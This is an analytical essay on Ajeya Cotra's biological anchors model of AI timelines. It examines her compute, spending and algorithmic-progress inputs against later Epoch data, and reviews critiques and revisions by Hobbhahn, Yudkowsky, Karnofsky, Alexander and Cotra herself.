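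She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. That is a gain of 1.26 to 1.41 times a year. Multiplying the yearly growth from prices, spending and algorithms gives

1.32 × 1.41 × (1.26 to 1.41) ≈ 2.4 to 2.6

The number of years needed to reach a given amount of compute is the number of orders of magnitude remaining divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude below 3 × 10³⁴. At 2.6 times a year, the increase takes 11 ÷ 0.42, or 26 years, and at 2.4 times it takes 30. Counting from 2020, the training run becomes affordable between 2046 and 2050.

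Constant growth is a simplification, because Cotra projects faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later. In 2019 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by what AlphaStar cost to train. At her projected prices, $1 billion in 2025 would buy about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than steady growth from GPT-3 would have reached by then. This makes the date about five years earlier. Once spending hits the cap, effective compute grows less than twofold a year, but only 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude remain by then, so the slower growth delays the date by only one to two and a half years. With both corrections, the training run becomes affordable between about 2042 and 2047.

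### A figure taken from image classifiers

Cotra's algorithm figure rests mainly on one study. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown studied networks that label photographs. They took six leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model, EfficientNet B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

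Cotra had two other pieces of evidence, both from outside neural networks. The first was a similar trend that Hernandez and Brown cited in commercial software for optimisation problems. On fixed hardware, the time to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. The second was a 2013 study by Katja Grace of progress in six fields of computing. Cotra did not examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months.

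She then adjusted her estimate towards slower progress, for reasons given in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Labelling photographs is a narrow task with a clear score, and many researchers could work directly on improving it. No transformative model existed to work on, so improvements would have to come indirectly, from work on other systems. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement, and halving the total compute could require progress on all of them.

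These worries were sensible in 2020, but Cotra acknowledged that they settled little. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component, and that she expected many readers to change her figure, some in the other direction. The adjustment explains only part of her long timeline. With the original 16-month halving time, algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.7 a year and effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.1. At constant growth, crossing the gap of 11 orders of magnitude would then take 22 years, only four to eight years less than with her adjusted figure.

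### How the inputs compare with the data

John Crox compared forecasts of this kind with newer data in a 2025 post, *Takeoff speeds update*. He was assessing Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a successor to Cotra's, but the same data are also relevant to her inputs. The table shows her projected yearly growth beside the Epoch AI measurements Crox used.

| Input | Cotra's projection after 2025 | Epoch's measurements, as Crox gives them |
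|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 times a year | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Spending on a training run | 1.4 times | about 2.5 times |
| Training compute | 1.9 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Algorithms | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.4 to 2.6 times | about 12 times |

Multiplying Epoch's figures for prices and spending does not quite give its figure for training compute, as Crox acknowledges. The price figure also depends on the years measured.

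Many readers know this comparison from Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten, which gives slightly different numbers. He credits Crox with a table in which compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7. He writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected growth by a factor of 3.6 a year. This is probably a slip, since 3.6 is the measured growth in compute alone. Cotra's inputs give about 2.5, and Crox reports the same figure for Davidson's model.

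The slip makes the forecast look better than it was. At 3.6 times a year, an increase of 11 orders of magnitude takes about 20 years, while with Cotra's actual inputs it takes 26 to 30. At 10.7 times a year, it takes just under 11 years. Crox's figure of 12 would shorten that only to ten, so the choice between versions of Epoch's data hardly matters.

The comparison of growth rates is also a little unfair to Cotra on spending, because her doubling every two years applies only after 2025, while Epoch's measurements come mostly from before then. She had forecast a steep rise up to 2025, so the size of the largest budget is a better test. A commenter on *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5.

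Other forecasters did much worse on spending. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a tournament the institute ran. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, less than a tenth of what GPT-4.5 cost. Participants also expected computing prices to halve only every 4.1 years. Epoch's measurements imply a halving every 1.5 to 2.3 years, slightly faster than Cotra's 2.5 years.

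That leaves algorithmic progress as Cotra's largest error up to 2025. At Epoch's figure of tripling every year, algorithms become about 240 times as efficient in five years, compared with three to six times at Cotra's rate. Replacing only this input with Epoch's figure cuts the 26 to 30 years to about 15, and also using the measured growth in compute cuts it to less than 11.

Alexander's explanation is that Cotra relied on a task that had become easy. Matching AlexNet was a solved problem for most of the period that Hernandez and Brown studied, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. This explanation seems right, though incomplete. It also means that Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. She expected progress towards a transformative model to be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark because nobody could aim at it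 directly, but much of the field was working on language models, which improved at many tasks together.

Alexander goes further and suggests that correcting the algorithm figure alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views. He adds that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But in Crox's account, Epoch's growth rates moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034, about half of the shift to 2030. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He calls this cut the more debatable of his two changes.

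Developers also cannot keep up growth of 10.7 times a year indefinitely. Over 11 years, the hardware part of that growth would take the largest training run from 3 × 10²³ to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Crox expects energy supplies to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP, a shortage of data at around 10³⁰, and delays in moving data within data centres at around 10³¹. He also doubts that companies would spend close to $1 trillion on data centres unless they appeared to be very near general intelligence. In his central scenario, growth in compute falls from about 4 times a year to 2.5 times by the early 2030s, and growth from algorithms from 3 times to 2.25.

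### What counts as algorithmic progress

Researchers can count chips and look up their prices, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from how well different models perform. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute it took each year to reach a given level of performance. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Crox notes that the data were sparse, and that Ho and colleagues had to combine different tests and could not separate better algorithms from better training data.

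The last problem is that the number reflects better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the fall in training compute needed for a given capability, from either source, and calls the common name "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Suppose a company pays experts to write a million worked solutions and trains a model on them. The model may need far less compute to reach a given score, and the gain would be counted as an improvement in algorithms, although the company bought data. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same yearly factor of three as a fall in the cost of developing a model, to which new training techniques and better data both contribute.

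The rate may be much higher for more recent models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with a separate set of capability scores for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

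A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought the result too high and the older figure of 3 too low. Some of the difference comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation lowers the cost of matching a capability level that somebody has already reached, but the larger model has to exist first. Cotra's calculation concerns the first model to reach a new level, so a catch-up rate of 16 or 60 times a year would overstate the relevant growth. The catch-up rate is still useful for estimating how soon after the first transformative model others could afford to train one.

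The source of the measured gains is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reviews work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who tried to measure the effect of individual innovations. Five well-known refinements, including a newer way of encoding word order and a better method of splitting text into fragments, together reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The review suggests up to another factor of three for designs that use only part of the network for each fragment, and perhaps a further factor of two for tricks the study left out. Together these multiply to about nine. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they gain that much in two years, so most of the measured progress must have other sources, such as better data or techniques that let models handle long texts.

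One possible source is scale. In a footnote, Crox credits David Schneider-Joseph with the point that transformers, the network design behind today's language models, do better than older designs at the size of current models but worse in small ones. An experiment with small networks would therefore miss most of the benefit. But some measured gains come from tuning the settings of one family of models, and these may not carry over to the next.

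If the benefit of an algorithm depends on the size of the model, forecasters can't simply multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Some of the progress they credited to better algorithms would come from scaling up, and that part would shrink if budgets stopped growing. In Cotra's model, algorithms keep improving at the same rate after spending reaches its cap. The evidence that the benefit depends on model size is still thin, but such a dependence would affect the later decades of her forecast, when she expects compute to grow more slowly.

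The date depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the 11 orders of magnitude take 15 years when algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate in Crox's conservative scenario. They take just under 11 years at a factor of 3 and about six at a factor of 16. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that Cotra's model uses single fixed values for price halving times and algorithmic efficiency, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Later measurements support him, since the estimates still vary widely after several more years of data.

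### Compute and spending up to late 2026

Training compute, which all these forecasts track, is now a less complete measure of what AI companies buy. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that much of the recent speed-up came from letting models work longer on each question after training. Earlier numbered GPT models each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much as GPT-4, and at most about ten times. This estimate is rough because it comes from a chatbot's summary of Epoch's figures. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time these "reasoning" models appeared.

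Cotra's framework has no separate input for computing done after training, which means that capability can rise faster than growth in training compute would suggest. This doesn't make her compute forecast wrong, since GPT-4.5 used considerably more training compute than GPT-5. The extra computing costs money each time somebody uses the model, so it can't cheaply replace larger training runs.

The supply of chips is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Computing power is unevenly spread. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has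 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A company's compute budget also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it isn't directly comparable with Cotra's figure for a single run. By the estimate above, GPT-4.5 cost about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Cotra projected that the largest run of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion. A company that devoted the same 6% share to that run would need to spend roughly $25 billion a year on compute. Cotra expected spending to grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year after 2025. If the cost of the largest run instead kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year from GPT-4.5's $400 million, it would overtake her projection by 2027 and reach about $39 billion in 2030, compared with her projection of less than $6 billion.

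## Combining the parts into a probability for each year

Cotra's model combines the anchors and the trends by simulation. It makes many random guesses at how much compute transformative AI needs, then counts how many of them somebody could pay for by a given year. Each guess goes through four steps:

1. The program picks an anchor at random, using Cotra's weights, and draws a compute requirement from that anchor's range. One time in ten it picks "none of these", which means a requirement above the evolution anchor.
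2. For each year up to 2100, it lowers the requirement to allow for better algorithms since 2020.
3. It multiplies the largest project's budget for that year by the number of FLOP a dollar buys.
4. If the project can buy at least as much compute as it needs, the guess counts as affordable in that year.

Cotra's starting figure for 2020 was 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. By 2040, for example, eight halvings of the price raise that to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹. A budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion by then, which buys 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the compute requirement every two and a half years, that run is equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A draw of 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon anchor's median, is therefore affordable in 2040, but a draw of 3 × 10³⁴, the medium-horizon anchor's median, is not.

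The share of affordable draws is the model's probability for that year:

| Year | Probability that the training run is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2036 | 17% |
| 2050 | 47% |
| 2100 | 78% |

The curve passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. It climbs by about two percentage points a year between 2036 and 2050, then by about 0.6 points a year for the rest of the century.

The median is later than the 2042 to 2047 that the medium-horizon anchor gives by itself, partly because a tenth of the draws lie above every anchor, so 56% of the others must be affordable before the total probability reaches half. The curve flattens because the inputs reach their limits. Once prices have fallen a millionfold, a dollar buys 10²³ FLOP. Even if the economy is then ten times the size of the US economy in 2020, 1% of it buys only about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The long-horizon anchor requires 10³⁸ FLOP, about 500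 times that amount, and only better algorithms can close the gap.

Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, as Epoch AI explains. She also thought the curve was too high for the early years, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could hold up a project that had enough money. She thought it was too low for the later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found some route other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Her own probability for 2036 was about 15%, only slightly below the model's.

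### What the spread leaves out

Nearly all the spread in the result comes from the first step. The draws cover about 22 orders of magnitude, reflecting uncertainty about the brain, the horizon length and the choice of anchor. But in every draw, prices fall and algorithms improve at the rates Cotra chose.

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Ajeya Cotra whether the uncertainty inside her model was larger than the uncertainty about the model itself. She thought it was, though she called the uncertainty about the model considerable. The largest error up to 2025 turned out to be in one of the model's fixed rates, the one for algorithmic progress, though her view was understandable given the model's 22-digit range.

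Marius Hobbhahn objected to these fixed rates in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and proposed replacing them with distributions that change over time.

With Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year instead, the factor would be about 5.6, and effective compute would grow as much in 16 years as it does in 30 at the slower rate. The probability that her model gives for 2050 would then apply to 2036. The table shows the result for each rate, and for a forecaster who gives the faster one a one in four chance. These rough figures ignore Cotra's limits on prices, budgets and algorithms.

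| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Affordable by 2036 | Affordable by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times (Cotra's rate) | 17% | 47% |
| 3 times | 47% | about 68% |
| Three to one in favour of the slower rate | about 25% | about 52% |

Mixing the rates raises the 2036 figure by half but brings the median forward by only about three years. The change mattered to Open Philanthropy because it was asking about the next 10 to 20 years, where the fixed rate caused the largest errors. A forecaster who cared mostly about the median could easily have thought the extra work pointless. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

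A distribution would have helped only if it had included rates this high, and Cotra had little evidence for them in 2020. The fastest trend she cited was a halving every 13 months, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Using that as the faster rate in the same mixture gives only about 20% by 2036. Hobbhahn's criticism is correct, but fixing the problem he identified would have corrected only part of the model's error.

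Hobbhahn also reran the model with his own inputs. His best guess was that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that the AI model would be about a third the size of the brain, compared with ten times its size in Cotra's estimate. He also cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% and the genome anchor's to 1%. These changes moved the median from 2052 to 2036. The shift is not due to the algorithm estimate alone, because by Cotra's formula the smaller AI model by itself reduces the neural network anchors by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly seven years of growth.

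He then widened his personal forecast by hand to allow for what the model left out, giving a probability of 10% by 2028, 50% by 2041 and 75% by 2058. That range is still much narrower than Cotra's, whose 75% date was about 2085, because faster growth brings all the dates closer together. By December 2023 he thought even these dates were too late, and put his median at 2030 or earlier.

### From affordable to built

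After a training run becomes affordable, a company still has to decide to spend the money, engineer the system and train it, and then people have to put it to use. Hobbhahn guessed that this would take up to four years. Cotra set a high threshold for the last step. She told Filan that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of 25.

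She thought transformative AI could arrive before or after the training run became affordable. Several specialised systems, perhaps with some hand-written code, might transform the economy before anyone could afford to train one general model. Transformative AI might arrive later if a company had enough computing power but lacked the data or simulated environments to train the model.

Data could be a serious obstacle. The medium-horizon anchor needs about 10¹⁴ samples, with a median length of nearly nine hours. One reader of Cotra's later work cited an estimate that the public supply of text is about 3.2 trillion fragments. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* replied that the framework can handle such worries, because someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the compute requirement and replace the algorithm trend with a trend in data collection. That works in principle,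 but the user then has to forecast data collection, which is the hard part.

The model also has no input for a war, a pandemic, a law that stops large training runs, or a new kind of hardware such as optical computing. Cotra said in the report that she had not tried to model events that interrupt research, so her forecast is conditional on research continuing more or less normally. One critic pointed out that governments could easily control chip factories, and that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast of this kind would look bad in hindsight. A conditional forecast is still useful to a government deciding whether to regulate, since it estimates what would happen without regulation. But it shouldn't be quoted as the unconditional chance that transformative AI will arrive.

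### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Her new probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She chose these by judgement rather than by running a new simulation. The 2036 figure had more than doubled, which she calculated was equivalent to treating what she had seen and thought since 2020 as three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

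The biggest reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI has to be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the AI could then speed up the development of its successors. If people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, and AIs working as developers made the field ten times faster, it would take one year. This argument holds only if human labour is what limits the pace of research. A commenter objected that computing is also a major bottleneck, particularly for the largest experiments, and that more researchers would not remove it. That objection makes a tenfold speed-up less likely, though there would still be some speed-up.

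The lower bar also shortened the effective horizon. Cotra's main argument for long horizons was that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that such learning was coming to require little compute to train, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models to about the size of the brain. Language models have a horizon of about one second, while her old short-horizon anchor was centred on about 32 seconds. At her original growth rates, that difference amounts to nearly four years.

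She also changed how she projected spending and technical progress. She had extrapolated both as simple lines, but now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, and AI itself to do some of that research. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this makes the forecast about two and a half years earlier. She did not give a new measurement of the rate of algorithmic progress, although a commenter asked whether she still believed her earlier figure.

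Her remaining reasons came from recent progress in AI. Deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, though it could have, and this made her modestly more confident that scaling would keep working. Progress on some benchmarks had also been much faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much weight to give this.

She had two reasons for later dates, which she considered much weaker. The Chinchilla result implied that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed. Companies had also been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products (ChatGPT came out less than four months later), so either the models were less impressive than they looked or economic impact was harder to achieve.

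Readers noticed that Cotra's new numbers rise unevenly, by almost four percentage points of probability a year between 2036 and 2040, then by one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that a spending boom should produce a bump, since budgets can't keep rising so fast once they are large. A commenter agreed that spending growth would slow at some point, but said her numbers made sense only if she was quite sure it would slow right around 2040. Cotra had warned that the numbers were volatile. She also worried that she might be biased against a big revision, because it would make her earlier work look worse, and biased toward early dates, because most of her friends already expected AI soon.

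### What she has said since

Cotra now works at METR, and her recent forecasts are mostly about what AI will do within a year. At the end of 2024 she made predictions for 2025, which she scored in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated the leading AI companies' annual revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the figure was about $30.5 billion.

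That same month she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. In 2022 she had come to see a milestone of this kind as enough to make AI transformative. In her 2020 model, the probability that the training run would be affordable before 2030 was only 8%.

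Within two months, Cotra thought her January forecasts for software engineering were much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She had expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of 24 hours by December. In February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it lowered in early March to about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, after fixing a bug. Cotra raised her end-of-year forecast to over 100 hours. Other forecasters had told her that a 10% probability of full automation in 2026 seemed a bit high, but she now thought it was about right. She considered automation a lot more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI systems still lacked research judgement and creativity, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

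In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

In November 2026, Cotra's colleagues at METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. In her latest comment, Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

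## The dispute over whether biological anchors can date anything

Hobbhahn and Crox kept Cotra's kind of model and changed the inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach worthless. He argued this in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue in which he gives much the same answer to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, an unnamed forecaster in about 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020.

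### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks brains and chips use computation too differently for the brain's computation to date AGI, just as they use energy too differently for its power consumption to do so. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks people accept the comparison for computation only because they don't know how a brain computes or how the first AGI will. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, for example, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another, which may let it do some of the brain's work with much less computation.

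He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He compares this to his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, it wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows the current minimum.

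Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec, who estimated in 1988, largely from the retina, that a brain does 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010. They reached it in 2008, without producing AGI. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec protests that even an error of three orders of magnitude would shift his date by only about ten years. But the bigger problem was that his estimate left out the computing needed for training. In 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it, and Moravec had no way of knowing that training would later take vastly more computing than running the trained model. A machine of the speed he had in mind would have needed about 950 years to train GPT-3. Cotra included training in her estimate, but Yudkowsky expected her to have left out something equally important.

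He also denied that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent a change of paradigm. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, he reasoned, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he thought plainly false. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a machine learning contest, combined 107 models because researchers had no standard way to get a better answer by putting much more computing into one model. If AGI came as late as 2040, he expected its makers to use a method that nobody yet knew.

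Yudkowsky finally argued that the true date was probably earlier than Cotra's. This is the weakest part of his argument, since an unknown method could just as well need more computing. The character representing Open Philanthropy in his dialogue raises this problem, and Yudkowsky concedes that he is making two separate claims. The first is that the method reveals very little about dates, and the second is that Cotra's dates are too late. The second claim comes from his own view of AI, and he supports it by pointing out that knowledge accumulates and that developers look for cheaper methods. But Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that Moravec's forecast was too early, so past failures give no reason to think that the next forecast of this kind will be too late.

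### Does more computing bring new methods?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the labour going into AI had grown by only a few. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments and makes new methods worth trying. If paradigms tend to appear once the hardware for them exists, the growth of computing is a reasonable guide to when they will appear.

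Paul Christiano offered figures from chess, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner, Fritz, used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand. But more hardware alone could not have brought Fritz to the level of 2015. Hardware therefore looks more important for matching an old result, while software looks more important for reaching a new one. Transformative AI would be a new result, so on this point the chess figures support Yudkowsky's position.

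Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method improves with more computing only up to a limit, and that new methods mainly raise the limit. Computing could then still determine how fast AI improves, provided researchers found each new method in time. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised the same objection as Yudkowsky, doubted that one smooth relation between computing and performance would hold across such different methods.

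### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky answered later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, and if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computing had roughly this kind of record. This answers well the charge that the reasoning would work equally well for electricity. It shows that computing matters, but doesn't show that the amount the brain does is the threshold.

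David Schneider-Joseph later noticed a related problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Most of Cotra's comparisons between nature and human technology had little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Solar panels, for example, can improve without any change in how well networks learn. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the biological estimate leaves out the level of knowledge.

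Karnofsky also defended Moravec, whose forecast he thought impressive for 1988. If AGI arrived in 2030, Moravec would have been 20 years too early and Cotra 20 years too late, but Moravec was forecasting 42 years ahead and Cotra only ten. Moravec's cruder forecast would therefore look better, which would weaken both Yudkowsky's use of it as an example of failure and the idea that Cotra had fixed the method.

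Yudkowsky had added that AI forecasts always seem to put the event 30 years away, a pattern known as Platt's Law, and that Cotra's estimate of 2050 fitted it exactly. Karnofsky doubted the pattern. Matthew Barnett at first thought it held up well, but after fitting a line to past forecasts he agreed that the match was poor, although it improved when he dropped all dates after 2100. The model doesn't always give an answer of 30 years, since Hobbhahn's inputs gave 14.

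### Whether a bound can support a median

Karnofsky mainly replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had already said that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. The reasoning is that once somebody can afford to build transformative AI by one expensive route, somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one, so a new paradigm could only bring the date forward.

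On this reading, the model's 47% for 2050 means at least 47%, and its median of 2052 is the latest the median should be. But Cotra also published 2050 as her median. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her explaining that her probabilities should in principle be underestimates, but that other considerations push the other way, so she treated them as "a rough central estimate". She admitted that she was weighing many considerations in her head.

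Suppose that in the cases where the expensive route is still unaffordable in 2050, there is a 30% chance that somebody has found a cheaper one. That raises the probability of transformative AI by that year from 47% to 63%. If there is also a one in four chance that missing data, regulation or something else has held the project up, the probability falls back to 47%. If the chance of a hold-up is one in ten, it falls only to 57%. Cotra's model estimates neither chance, so her median depends on a judgement that the two roughly cancel.

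A bound therefore can't support a median by itself, but it can support a minimum probability. Karnofsky mainly used it this way, to counter the common view that transformative AI was too remote to think about. He also conceded that the report gave people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons no argument for changing their minds. This means that nobody should treat the model's 8% for 2030 as evidence against that date.

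Even the minimum holds only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky thought it probably didn't, and guessed that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". But Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design, with decades of further work, was a strong contender.

### Is the model just an assumption about hardware?

According to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist instead argued that Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer hardware, will continue. If it does, somebody will eventually have enough computing power for almost anything, even a simulation of evolution.

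Without cheaper hardware, Cotra's central anchor, the medium-horizon one, would stay out of reach for the whole century. She allowed better algorithms to cut its requirement by at most about a factor of a thousand, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 2020 prices, even the smaller training run would cost $300 trillion, about 14 times the annual output of the US economy. In 2045, after the price of computation had halved ten times, it would cost about $300 billion, which is within her spending cap for that year.

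Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful for calculating a date from them. The meteor comparison is too generous to the model, because an end to the price trend within 30 years was far more likely than a meteor. But Alexander is right that the trend doesn't produce a date without an estimate of how much computing is needed. In Cotra's model, prices eventually level off, and the evolution anchor's median estimate of the computing needed is still unaffordable in 2100.

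Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost as an aside, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks this turned out to be the more important point.

### The 2026 exchange

Alexander returned to the subject in early 2026 and argued that the structure of Cotra's model had been sound, since more computing had driven progress and better methods had multiplied its effect. He attributed most of the error in the model's date to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress.

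The limit on algorithmic gains was a second problem. At the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch reports, algorithms reach Cotra's thousandfold limit in just over six years. After that, only lower computing prices and larger budgets can close the gap. A faster rate with the old limit therefore moves the medium-horizon date by a few years at most. To get a date near 2030, a forecaster also has to raise the limit, which was Cotra's judgement of how much the methods could improve. Yudkowsky had said that she was underestimating this potential for improvement.

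*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, published that February, rejects the defence altogether. It compares Cotra's averaging to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth, drawn from a range that runs from the return of Christ to gifts of alien technology. The extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister would still stop trusting the economist. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of two, because five such errors usually combine to less than a factor of five. They fail when one step has no connection with reality, and the essay puts Cotra's worm-based evolution anchor in that category.

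The analogy is unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra included as a near upper limit and weighted at 10%. The suspicion was also directed at the wrong part of the report, since the inputs that failed came from measurements of real AI systems and from a judgement about future methods. But the essay is right that if the extremes cancel out, that is not evidence for the middle.

The two sides also disagree about whether a paradigm shift has happened. Alexander sees none since 2020, and thinks the shift to models that reason at length before answering is too small to count. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* calls that shift exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, though it grants that it felt smaller than the switch to transformers.

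Yudkowsky wrote in his 2021 essay that even a small shift within deep learning would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant if costs then halved faster than every two years. Algorithms that improve threefold a year halve the cost about every seven or eight months. No single invention did this, but by his standard the combined improvement was large enough to ruin the calculation. As Alexander maintains, the model also already had a term for this improvement. The two men largely describe the same error, but disagree about whether it discredits the method.

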